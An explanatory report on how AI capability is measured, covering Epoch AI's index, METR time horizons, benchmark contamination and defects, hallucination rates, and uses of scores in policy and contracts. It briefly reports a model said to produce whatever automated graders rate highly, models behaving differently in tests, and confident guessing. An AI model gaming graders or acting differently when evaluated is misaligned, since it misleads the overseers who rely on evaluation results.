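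In practice, the change helps with comparing two models. When their ranges overlapped, the old method did not show how likely it was that one was really ahead. Epoch AI can now estimate this by counting the share of draws in which one model scores higher than the other. Bogaart and colleagues give GPT-6 Astra a 72% probability of being more capable than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and a 99% probability of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. A regulator might act on the second comparison and want more tests before acting on the first. Scores moved by only about 1 point on average for models stronger than GPT-4. Barry (2026) presents better-justified uncertainty as the main benefit of the change in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*.

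The two reference models have no error range because Epoch AI fixes their scores at 130 and 150. Every other model's range describes its position relative to those two. Before the revision, the ranges were already narrow near the reference models and wide far from them. GPT-5.1's range was about 2 points across, while the range for Meta's much weaker LLaMA-7B was about 18.

The new method also estimates how noisy each benchmark is. It assumes that scores vary most when the expected score is 50% and less towards either end. If a benchmark's typical error is 5 percentage points at 50%, it is about 2 at 95%. But the curve is much flatter at 95%, so a given gain in capability raises the score only about a fifth as much as it would at 50%. Together, these effects make a capability estimate based on a score of 95% a little more than twice as uncertain as one based on a score of 50%.

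The LessWrong post *A benchmark is a sensor* instead assumes that noise is constant along the curve, and reaches a different answer. In its simplified model, a score of 50% on the hardest private FrontierMath problems determines an AI model's ECI to within 0.75 points, while a score of 95% determines it only to within 4. Under either assumption, Epoch AI needs a steady supply of harder benchmarks to keep the uncertainty ranges for the best models narrow.

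The new method cannot handle a score of exactly 100%, so Epoch AI enters 99.9% instead. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, objects that the results depend on this choice. This is probably because the curve flattens near 100%, so a small difference in score corresponds to a large difference in capability. With ARC-AGI's slope, a model with an expected score of 99% is about 22 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while one with an expected score of 99.9% is about 33 points above it. The choice of limit can therefore affect the scores of the top models, which policymakers care about most.

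### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures capability in a more familiar unit, time. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and then has AI models attempt the same tasks. For each model it fits an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the time people needed. The model's *time horizon* is the task length at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success.

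A model with a two-hour horizon is expected to complete half of the tasks that take a person two hours. Its success rate falls as tasks get longer, and at a typical rate of decline it might complete 73% of one-hour tasks and 27% of four-hour tasks. The horizon measures how long the tasks take a person, not how long the model works. Since the model is expected to fail half of the two-hour tasks, a two-hour horizon doesn't mean it can reliably replace two hours of labour.

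METR's measure is hardest to use for the most capable models. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* notes that the longest task in METR's TH1.1 set takes 30 hours and that very few take more than 16. If a model succeeds at more than half of the longest tasks, the task length at which its success rate would fall to 50% lies beyond the data, and METR has to extrapolate. The post predicted a horizon of about 40 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, and warned that METR might be unable to confirm it without longer tasks. Adding them is expensive because METR would have to pay skilled people to spend several days on each one.

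METR could use a stricter standard, such as the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. The same post predicted 5.5 hours for Mythos Preview on that standard, well within the range of task lengths. However, *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* argues that the published 80% horizons are wrong by a factor of about ten. It also finds that four different growth curves fit METR's results equally well. All four show the horizon doubling about every four months so far, but their forecasts differ widely.

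### How closely the two measures agree

Ho and colleagues checked their index against METR's results. Using about 60% of the models that appeared in both datasets, they fitted a straight line from capability to the logarithm of the time horizon, then predicted the horizons of the remaining 40%. The fit had an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be perfect prediction and 0 no better than guessing the average. The median R² was 0.62 across the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data for the same test, so the combined index predicts time horizons much better than a typical single benchmark.

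Their formula implies that one doubling of the time horizon corresponds to about 4.5 ECI points, which Epoch AI rounds to 5. At 15 points a year, the horizon doubles every four months, which matches the pace in METR's own data. The formula gives GPT-5 a horizon of about three hours. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 24 points higher, or nearly five doublings, so its horizon would be more than 80 hours if the relation still holds. METR's 30-hour task could not confirm such a figure, so the index has to be extrapolated where an independent check would be most useful.

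### Anthropic's internal index

Anthropic has built its own version of the ECI and reports it in its system cards, the technical documents it publishes with new models. It first did so for Claude Mythos Preview, as part of the evaluations its safety policy requires. Anthropic uses Epoch AI's method but adds results from tests it does not release. *Epoch AI*, a page of notes on the Mythos Preview system card, describes a dataset of about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public collection, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal.

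*Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, from the same set of notes, explains that the method can combine internal and public tests because it does not need every model to take every test. But few models have taken both kinds, so the two groups of tests are only weakly linked. A score of 160 on Anthropic's index is therefore not the same as 160 on Epoch AI's, and a law that referred only to "an ECI of 160" would be ambiguous.

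A small mistake by Anthropic showed how much an index depends on its reference models. The company gave the name Claude 3.5 Sonnet to two models, one released in June 2024 and an improved one released that October. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* reports that Anthropic's first published index gave the reference score of 130 to the October model instead of the June one. The two models are about 4 points apart on Epoch AI's scale, or three months of progress at the recent pace. Anthropic corrected the error in its next release.

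The same post reports that Anthropic's index predicts METR's 50% horizon almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.99. The extra tests may well make the index more precise. But the author had to read the values off a published chart, and Ho and colleagues warn that very high correlations can easily arise when only a few models appear in both datasets. They found an R² of 0.97 for FrontierMath alone, with about ten models, and did not trust it. Outsiders can't inspect the internal tests, so a government that used this index would depend on Anthropic's measurements of its own models.

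### Whether the axis has a natural unit

The claim that progress has become twice as fast holds only if the ECI is an interval scale. Epoch AI treats it as one and suggests that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as a rise from 140 to 150.

The benchmark scores do not establish this. We could replace every capability C with K = e^C and every difficulty D with L = e^D. The formula for the expected score would become K^α / (K^α + L^α), which is about as simple as the original and predicts exactly the same scores, so no test result could show which scale is right. But the best models' average gain of 0.55 units a year, which is roughly linear on the old scale, becomes exponential growth of about 73% a year on the new one.

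Rescaling the index can even remove the acceleration. One way is to keep every value below the April 2024 frontier the same and count each unit above it as half a unit. If the benchmark curves are bent to match, this scale also predicts every score correctly and ranks the models in the same order, but it shows progress after April 2024 as no faster than before. The speed-up in the published index therefore depends on the assumption that all the benchmarks follow the same S-shaped curve, apart from their difficulty and slope. There is no obvious reason why a general knowledge quiz and a test of long programming tasks should share the same curve.

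Equal gains in METR's time horizon, which is measured in hours, need not be equal gains in capability. If the horizon doubles every four months, the gain in hours over the past four months equals all earlier gains combined. Few people would say the same about capability. The exponential growth may have more to do with how long people take than with how AI improves, since a problem that is somewhat harder for a person can easily take ten times as long. Pretraining loss, which a later section considers as the basis for a limit on development, also has exact units, but equal reductions in loss need not bring equal gains in useful ability.

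### Could both indexes share the same error?

METR's time horizon began growing faster in 2024, as did the ECI, but the two measures may share a flaw. Around the time that reasoning models appeared, researchers introduced many new benchmarks in mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, which those models are good at. If an index gives more and more weight to such tests, the models will seem to improve faster even if their overall abilities do not.

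Long tasks can have a similar effect. Suppose a task has ten steps and fails if any step goes wrong. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the task 35% of the time. At 95% per step, it completes the task 60% of the time, so a gain of 5 percentage points on each step becomes a gain of 25 points on the task. METR's tasks range from single actions that take seconds to projects that take many hours. As models move from the short tasks to the long ones, a steady improvement in per-step reliability could look like a sudden acceleration.

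The statistical method is meant to correct for this by giving the long tasks a steeper slope, and METR's and Epoch AI's calculations both allow for differences in difficulty. But METR fits one slope for each model across all its tasks, and the ECI has relatively few results that link the older tests to the newer ones. The size of the acceleration in METR's data is also uncertain. Ho and colleagues cite a fall in the doubling time from seven months to four, a speed-up of 75%, while Epoch AI estimates a speed-up of 40%, starting in October 2024.

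### What can be said in the index's defence

The scale is a convention, but the data still limit which conventions are reasonable. The bent scale that removes the acceleration works only if every benchmark's curve changes shape at the same level of capability, which the best models happened to reach in April 2024. Nobody has given an independent reason to expect that. Assuming a single curve for all benchmarks is simpler and works fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, Ho and colleagues found an average R² of 0.81 between predicted and actual scores. The index also predicted time horizons, which were not used to build it. A shared flaw could explain why the index and time horizons both sped up in 2024, but it does not explain well why models rank in much the same order on both.

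Two checks would help show how much of the acceleration is real. Epoch AI could score each model using only benchmarks that existed before the model did, so that nobody could have designed them around its strengths. It could also repeat the calculation with other S-shaped curves. If the acceleration disappeared in either case, the claim that the pace of progress has doubled would be seriously doubtful. If it remained in both, the claim would be stronger but still unproven, because new abilities might matter more or less than benchmark scores suggest.

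Many uses of the index don't depend on how its scale is stretched. For example, Kimi K3 reached its score about four months after the leading models first did. Stretching the scale wouldn't change that delay, because measuring it requires only that the index puts the models in the right order.

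## What a capability score can and cannot tell a decision-maker

A health ministry that wants software to summarise patient records might start with whichever model tops the indexes. To choose that model because of its ranking, the ministry has to assume that it has the abilities its scores suggest, that it can use them in real work, that it will behave acceptably (by admitting what it doesn't know, for example), and that patients will be better off as a result. Any one of these assumptions can be false while the rest are true, so each needs its own evidence.

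Psychologists use the term *construct validity* for how well the evidence supports treating a test score as a measure of a particular ability or trait. The same score can support one interpretation but not another. For example, passing a written driving exam is good evidence that someone knows the road signs but poor evidence that they can park.

### From a test score to an ability

For about a year and a half, SWE-bench Verified was a standard test of how well AI models write software. It consists of 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets a description of the problem and the code from before the repair, and has to write a fix. Hidden tests then check that the fix works and breaks nothing else. OpenAI created the set in 2024 by having engineers review 1,699 problems from an older benchmark and throwing out the defective ones.

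OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, for reasons it gives in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. Slow progress near the top can mean that a benchmark is *saturated*, so it no longer separates the leading models, or that the remaining problems are hard. To find out which, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. In 59.4% of them, the tests or the description had defects that could make even a perfect programmer fail.

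One problem is to make a diagram tool take account of a certain kind of note in the code. The hidden tests require a function named "get_annotation", but the description never mentions that name, so a correct fix that uses a different name fails. In another problem, the description covers one fault in a mathematical function, while the tests check for three.

About 82 problems, or 16% of the full set, are defective. If a model can pass those only by luck or by having seen the answers, the highest score it can earn by skill is about 84%. The best models were already within about 3 points of that.

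Many models had been trained on some of the answers. The problems come from public code that developers also use for training, so a test's questions or answers can end up in the training data, which is called *contamination*. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them required a setting called "edit_only" that the description did not specify, and the model's written reasoning included roughly which version of the software had introduced it. Those 31 problems make up 6.2% of the set, slightly more than the six-month rise in the best score. Some of the 31 may have been lucky guesses, and older models may have solved a few of them too, but memorized answers could account for much of the apparent progress.

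OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. All three could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions. Google's model could reproduce the fix from a problem's identification number alone. OpenAI does not give the number of contaminated problems for each model, so nobody can use its audit to correct the published scores. Defective tests lower scores and contamination raises them, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out. A model that is better at programming could rank lower because it was trained on less public code.

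OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, where the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after an audit of the 731 public tasks. A review by AI agents under human supervision found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by engineers found 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. A model that passed only the sound tasks could score no more than about 70%, so the leading model must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least a tenth of the benchmark. Some defects make tasks easier. In 9.4% of the tasks, the engineers found tests that checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass. OpenAI uses evaluations like these to make decisions about safety and release, so such errors could affect those decisions as well as model rankings.

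Test designers can check for contamination by keeping some questions private. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis did this with its test of factual knowledge, described in *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Across 86 models, scores averaged 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones, whereas memorised answers would have made them higher. Designers can also use material too new to be in the training data. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen those vulnerabilities in training, so it built another version of the test from vulnerabilities of the previous three months. A perfect score also does not show how far the ability extends. On ExploitGym, a different test of the same skill, Astra succeeded 42.4% of the time.

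Scores also depend on the tools and time a model gets. Testers run a model inside a *scaffold*, a program that gives it files, carries out its commands and returns the results. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes a major upgrade to its scaffold in February 2026, so any difference between scores from before and after would partly reflect the upgrade. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, gave GPT-5 the same 240 freelance projects with two scaffolds. It completed four (1.7%) when it worked through typed commands and two (0.8%) when it operated a computer's screen and mouse, a difference that chance could explain. Effort settings, which control how long a model works on an answer, can also affect scores. On AA-Omniscience, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 64 at "high" effort and 67 at "max".

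Safeguards can also change a model's score. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a product page that compares leading models, explains that Fable 5.2 passes many questions about biology and cybersecurity to less capable models. For several tests in those fields, Anthropic therefore reports the score of a related model, Mythos 5.2. An agency needs the score with safeguards on if it is worried about criminals using the public product, and the score without them if it is worried about thieves copying the model.

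### From ability to finished work

A model may have an ability and still fail to produce work that anyone would pay for. Mazeika and colleagues, at the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, built the Remote Labor Index to test whether models can produce such work. Its projects include architectural plans, animation, games and data analysis, and most came from experienced freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace. Each project has the original instructions, the files the freelancer worked from, and the finished product. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, and all 240 together cost $143,991.

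Three people compare each piece of AI work with the freelancer's, and the majority decides whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, met that standard on 2.5% of the projects, or about six. Most were low-priced, and together they were worth $1,720. Two other agents met it on about five each, so they trailed Manus by only about one project. The judges classed 46% of all the AI work as poor and 36% as incomplete, including eight-second videos when the client had asked for eight minutes. The agents did best at sound editing, logos, written reports and simple interactive charts.

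In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 (at "high" effort). Two other leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored about 21%. The table shows these results alongside the same models' scores on three other tests of office and computer work.

| Test | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.1 (operating a computer) | 89.3% | 87.2% | 79.5% |
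| AA-Briefcase (spreadsheets, memos, presentations) | 66.1% | 61.2% | 52.0% |
| AutomationBench (business workflows) | 51.4% | 42.5% | 41.4% |
| Remote Labor Index | 41.3% | 21.3% | 20.8% |

Models with similar capability scores can differ in how useful they are. Fable 5.2 scores 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and GPT-6 Astra scores 169, but Fable 5.2 completed twice as many projects.

The index predicts better when we combine it with earlier results. GPT-5, at 150 on the index, completed 1.7% of the projects, and GPT-6 Astra, at 169, completed 20.8%. An S-shaped curve of the kind Epoch AI uses, drawn through those two points, gives about 35% for a model at 174, or about 40% if we use GPT-5's weaker result of 0.8%. Both are close to the actual 41.3%. The close match is partly luck, because we made the calculation with hindsight and from only two models, one of which completed just a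 handful of projects. But it suggests that a general index can help forecast practical results once somebody has measured a few models on the task. Nobody had done that before October 2025, and nobody could have told from GPT-5's score of 150 that it would fail on 98% of freelance projects.

A score near zero is also a poor guide to how long AI will keep failing at a task. Mazeika and colleagues wrote that AI was "far from capable" of handling the demands of remote work, and 13 months later a model could do 41% of their projects. Their data already showed newer models improving steadily when judges compared pairs of AI work products with each other, a method that shows improvement even when both products fail.

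The index behind the 41.3% leaves out work that involves talking to clients or working in a team, and it gives a $50 logo the same weight as a $5,000 animation. The judging may also become less reliable as AI work improves. Judges agreed with each other 94.4% of the time in 2025, but agreement is easy when nearly everything fails. Two judges who each accepted 3% of the work at random would agree 94% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the products become more complex.

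An employer would also have to find the failures. The judges took 11 minutes on average to assess each product, but they could compare it with a professional's finished version, which an employer normally doesn't have. Each employer would have to decide whether the remaining savings justify the cost.

Pass-or-fail scoring can hide how good the failed work is. GDP.pdf tests how well models answer questions from long professional documents, and Artificial Analysis (2026) gives credit only if an answer meets every criterion set by experts. GPT-6 Astra passes 33.2% of the time. The test has 1,275 criteria for 100 documents, or about 13 per document. If each document has one task and the criteria are independent, a model that met 92% of the criteria would also pass about a third of the time. Work that is 92% right could be valuable to an accountant who checks and completes it, but dangerous to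 a firm that sends it straight to a customer.

Even which model ranks first can depend on the grading method. Fable 5.2 beats Opus 5.5 on AA-Briefcase when graders use a list of criteria, but Opus 5.5 is slightly ahead when graders compare finished products in pairs. The health ministry would learn more by trying the models on 50 of its own patient records than from any of these tests.

### From ability to behaviour

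A model that knows more may still be worse at admitting what it doesn't know. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, set out to measure both, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and business. A model can answer or decline. Artificial Analysis defines the *hallucination rate* as the share of wrong answers among all the questions that a model did not get right:

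hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

A model with a rate of 100% always guesses when it doesn't know, and one with a rate of 0% never gives a wrong answer.

In autumn 2026, the leading models guessed at very different rates. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, published by Artificial Analysis in October, reports a rate of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, although the two models scored 59 and 60 on the firm's general Intelligence Index. GPT-6.2 Astra, which overtook both in November, guessed 59% of the time, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). A decision-maker could not have worked out these differences from the general scores.

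Fable 5.2 has the best accuracy on the current version of the test, at 79%. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, is 67, so it gets about 12% of questions wrong. That is more than half of the 21% it doesn't get right, so the most knowledgeable model guesses more often than not when it doesn't know the answer. Artificial Analysis reports that the same rate is only 8% for LFM3-1.7B, a model so small that it presumably knows very little and mostly declines to answer.

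Which model the ministry should choose depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. Suppose a more cautious model got 65% right and had a hallucination rate of 4%, so it answered 1.4% of all questions wrongly. If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one does c units of harm, Fable 5.2 is worth 79 − 12c per hundred questions and the cautious model 65 − 1.4c. The cautious model is better whenever c is above about 1.3. The published net score uses c = 1, so Fable 5.2 ranks higher. But c may be close to zero for someone looking for ideas, and it is surely far above 1.3 for a doctor checking a dose.

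The rate can also change with a model's settings. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was 11% at high effort, but Artificial Analysis now lists 4% at medium effort. A buyer would have to test the settings its staff will use.

General scores also leave out behaviour other than guessing. GPT-6.2 Astra ranks second on the Intelligence Index. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wanted, and complains that it tends to produce whatever an automated grader will rate highly. This is one commentator's judgement, though he reports that most of the feedback he has seen is also negative. Models may also behave differently in tests than in ordinary use.

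### From behaviour to effects on society

How much harm a model does depends heavily on how people use it. A model that is wrong 1% of the time gives ten million wrong answers if people ask it a billion questions, while a model that is wrong 12% of the time gives only 120,000 if people ask it a million. Tests of the models alone could not show which one does more harm or more good.

Under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, developers of the most powerful models have to assess *systemic risks*, meaning severe threats to health, safety or democracy across the Union. They have to consider a model's propensities (how it tends to behave) and affordances (what the setting where it is used makes possible) as well as its capabilities.

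Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, asked how much of this the usual benchmarks cover. They gathered 194,955 questions from six benchmarks, including MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, and BBQ, a test of social bias. Experts labelled a sample of 597 questions with the Code's 13 capabilities and 9 propensities. Three language models then labelled the same sample, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which agreed best with the experts, labelled the whole collection. A question could count towards several categories.

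On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned the tendency to hallucinate and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. Five questions tested autonomy, and none tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or carry out AI research.

The Code names four systemic risks but does not state which capabilities and propensities contribute to each, so the researchers decided that themselves. The table gives their totals and the number of questions about the most directly relevant abilities. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

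| Systemic risk | Questions counted | Share of all questions | Questions on the central ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | 642 on manipulating or deceiving people |
| CBRN | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17 on CBRN knowledge |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31 on offensive cyber skills |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | 0 on evading oversight or self-replication |

Prandi and colleagues conclude that the industry is well equipped to measure risks from misinformation and stereotyping. Given the last column, that conclusion is hard to accept for manipulation. Most of the 171,846 questions counted there are ordinary factual questions, included because a wrong answer is treated as a hallucination, which has little to do with a model's power to manipulate voters. The totals for the other risks are inflated as well. For example, the 813 questions on "misalignment" under loss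 of control mostly test knowledge of ethical theories from philosophy exams.

In other respects, the study may exaggerate the gap. The number of questions is a crude measure, since 50 good questions about making a virus could be more informative than 50,000 trivia questions. MMLU's test has only about 14,000 questions, so most of the 115,700 in the study are probably practice material distributed with it. The study also left out biological tests from SecureBio, although the researchers' own survey of developers found that OpenAI and Anthropic used them. And a random sample of 597 would probably contain none of the 17 CBRN questions, so the check against experts shows little about how well Gemini recognises such questions. Still, the main finding is convincing for the six benchmarks, because labelling errors could not plausibly account for MMLU's lack of questions that test whether a model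 can escape its overseers.

Developers have since published many more tests of dangerous abilities. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate evaluations for biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, as well as a section on deception. Anthropic's comparison covers finding software vulnerabilities and designing proteins. Self-improvement and AI research, two of the subjects for which Prandi and colleagues found no questions, now have tests.

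Scores on these tests are harder to compare than scores on the old ones. On CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test in Anthropic's table, each laboratory's score comes from a different set of tasks. Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber scored 61%, but the difference doesn't show which model is more dangerous. A regulator who wanted a common scale of danger would need the laboratories or an outside body to run the same tasks on every model.

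Even identical tasks would measure only ability. An attack also requires someone who wants to carry it out, access to the model without effective safeguards, and a target that has not fixed the vulnerability. Defenders can use the same ability to find the vulnerability first. To estimate harm, an agency would have to combine test results with information about all these factors, including incident reports and records of who has access.

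### Decisions that scores can support

Scores are most useful for ranking models, as long as the gaps are large. Fable 5.2 ranks first on both the Epoch Capabilities Index and the Intelligence Index, and it also led the Remote Labor Index results that Anthropic published. Rankings are less certain when scores are close. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) had GPT-6 Astra tied with Claude Fable 5.1, while Epoch AI gives Astra a 99% probability of being more capable. That probability accounts for noise in the scores, but not for the possibility that other benchmarks would give a different result.

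Scores can also show trends, provided that the measure stays the same or someone recalculates the old results. Version 4.0 of the Intelligence Index used harder tests, and the top score fell from 73 to 50, according to the technology news site The Decoder. A minister who saw only those two figures might have thought that AI had got worse. Short-term changes are hard to detect. Epoch AI gives GPT-4, released in March 2023, a score of 126.2, with a range of 120.8 to 130.1. GPT-4o came out 14 months later and scores 128.8, which is inside that range. GPT-5 scores 150, far above the range, so the improvement over two and a half years is clear.

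A third use is to decide when a model needs closer testing. General benchmarks are cheap compared with expert trials, so an agency could run them on every new model and investigate any large jump. A false alarm would cost the agency only the extra tests, so it could act on fairly weak evidence. In Anthropic's table, for example, Fable 5.2 scores 64.9% on a robotics simulation where Fable 5.1 scored 27.6%. A workplace safety regulator could reasonably respond by arranging trials with physical robots, long before it had grounds to change the rules on who may work beside them. An agency should be slower to treat a low score as proof of safety, because a poor scaffold or a low effort setting can hide an ability.

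## Using capability scales in public spending and private investment

Public funders based funding decisions on a shared scale long before anyone ranked language models. In the 1970s, NASA began to develop *technology readiness levels* to judge whether a new technology was mature enough to fly on a mission. The scale has had nine levels since the 1990s. At level 1, scientists have observed the basic principles behind an idea. At level 4, the parts work together in a laboratory, and at level 6, a prototype works in conditions close to real use. At level 9, the finished system has worked in actual operation.

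The European Union brought the scale into its research programmes in 2014. Its calls for proposals often state the level a project should reach, and some funding schemes accept only projects at certain levels.

The scale has well-known faults. Applicants often rate their own technology and have an incentive to report the level the funding call requires. The levels don't show how hard the next step will be, so moving from 6 to 7 might take one project a year and another a decade. Parts that are each at level 9 may still fail when connected. A level also applies only to a particular use. A battery that has worked for years in phones would start several levels lower in an aircraft.

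This last fault matters most for AI, because developers sell one model for thousands of uses. A language model could be at readiness level 9 for drafting emails and level 4 for scheduling a hospital's operating theatres. Readiness levels also record how far a technology has been shown to work, while the OECD's levels describe how demanding the ability is, so a funder could ask applicants for both.

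### Training, research and computing budgets

A labour ministry could offer retraining first to clerical workers, whose jobs score near zero on the OECD's gap index. Because retraining can take years, the ministry should train them for jobs that would still have a large gap if AI advanced by one level.

A fast-rising score may be a reason for research funders to spend less on that capability. If companies are already investing heavily in programming models, for example, a public grant for another one adds little. Funders can use a scale to see where AI is weak, but they still have to judge whether public money would make a difference there.

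A research council that provides computing to universities must choose between paying for the best commercial models and hosting open-weight ones. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found that open models cost 90% less than closed ones of the same measured intelligence, so the same budget would buy about ten times as much use. If open models reach today's best closed scores within several months, the council could reserve closed models for projects that can't wait that long. China's central and local governments leave more of the choice to companies. Taboga (2026), an economist at Italy's central bank, reports in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* that their measures include vouchers that lower the cost of computing power, data and model services.

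### How governments compare American and Chinese models

Governments now measure for themselves whether open models are several months behind. In April 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields. CAISI's method resembles Epoch AI's, but it works with individual questions, gives every question the same slope, and weights the five fields equally. On its scale, a model with a 400-point lead has ten times the odds of solving a task. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 at 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260, which makes GPT-5.5's odds about 14 times as high. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves 90% of the time, DeepSeek V4 should succeed about 39% of the time.

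CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the frontier, level with GPT-5. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, the model looked only about two months behind. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 are nearly equal on CAISI's three mathematics tests, where neither scores below 96%. But on PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another language, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and DeepSeek V4 only 44%. CAISI fixed its list of benchmarks before it saw the results, so it could not pick the ones that made the Chinese model look bad. But it also chose the fields and their weights, which affect the measured lag. Although DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks suggest a lag of about two months, its technical paper admits to three to six, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

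The lag also depends on the ability. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model, released in June 2026, matched an American model from December overall but one from February in cybersecurity, a lag of about four months. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found a similar lag in cybersecurity, with leading open models trailing closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

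Press accounts were more dramatic. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate that the performance gap had shrunk from 9% to 6% in a month. Such a percentage is hard to interpret when models score near the maximum on the tests. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model had beaten the best American models at building the visible part of websites, as judged by the evaluator Arena.

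A week later, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gave a different picture. The agencies asked models to turn 41 known flaws in browser software into attacks. Kimi K3 was never able to run code of its choice on the target, while the best models succeeded 20 times on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the leaders. Its overall cyber score has a wide error range because it comes from a single benchmark. An official deciding whether to restrict chip exports would care more about the agencies' results than Arena's, which would matter more to a web design firm.

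Officials also use these comparisons as publicity. When CAISI published an evaluation of earlier DeepSeek models, its parent agency, NIST, quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in the announcement: "The report is clear that American AI dominates". The Commerce Department promotes American industry, so it has an interest in that conclusion. Fixing the tests in advance and working with another country's institute make the results easier to trust. CAISI also took care to run GLM-5.2 fairly, using Z.ai's recommended wording for the mathematics questions. Without it, the scores would have been 5–10% lower.

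### The contract that depended on AGI

A very large deal between Microsoft and OpenAI depended for several years on a definition of AI capability. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Willison (2026) points out in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that a contract needs a more concrete definition.

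Willison cites press reports that the companies agreed in 2023 that AGI would arrive only when OpenAI had systems able to earn its earliest investors the maximum profits due to them, about $100 billion. Accountants can count profits, but profits are a poor measure of capability. A very capable model might earn little if rivals sold similar ones, and a weaker one could earn a lot with enough customers. The test also depended on what the systems could earn, rather than what they had already earned, so someone would still have had to forecast the profits.

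In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft added a requirement that an independent expert panel verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel did so. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end at the same point, or in 2030 if that came first. Its rights to models and products would last until 2032 whether or not AGI arrived. The panel addressed a conflict of interest, since OpenAI would have gained by declaring AGI early. The announcement did not name the experts or explain how they would decide.

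The arrangement lasted six months. In April 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced that the payments would continue through 2030 at the same percentage, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* both treat this as the end of the AGI clause. Microsoft said the changes were meant to provide flexibility and predictability, and did not mention any dispute over measurement. Even so, two companies with excellent lawyers and close knowledge of the technology replaced a capability test with a date and a sum of money. A legislature worried about dangerous models could not as easily do the same, because it would not know in advance when a model would become dangerous.

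### What companies tell investors

Microsoft's annual report shows $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026 and another $6.0 billion that OpenAI still owed, according to *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (Prior, 2026). The total includes other business as well as the revenue share, so it doesn't show how much money a declaration of AGI would have stopped.

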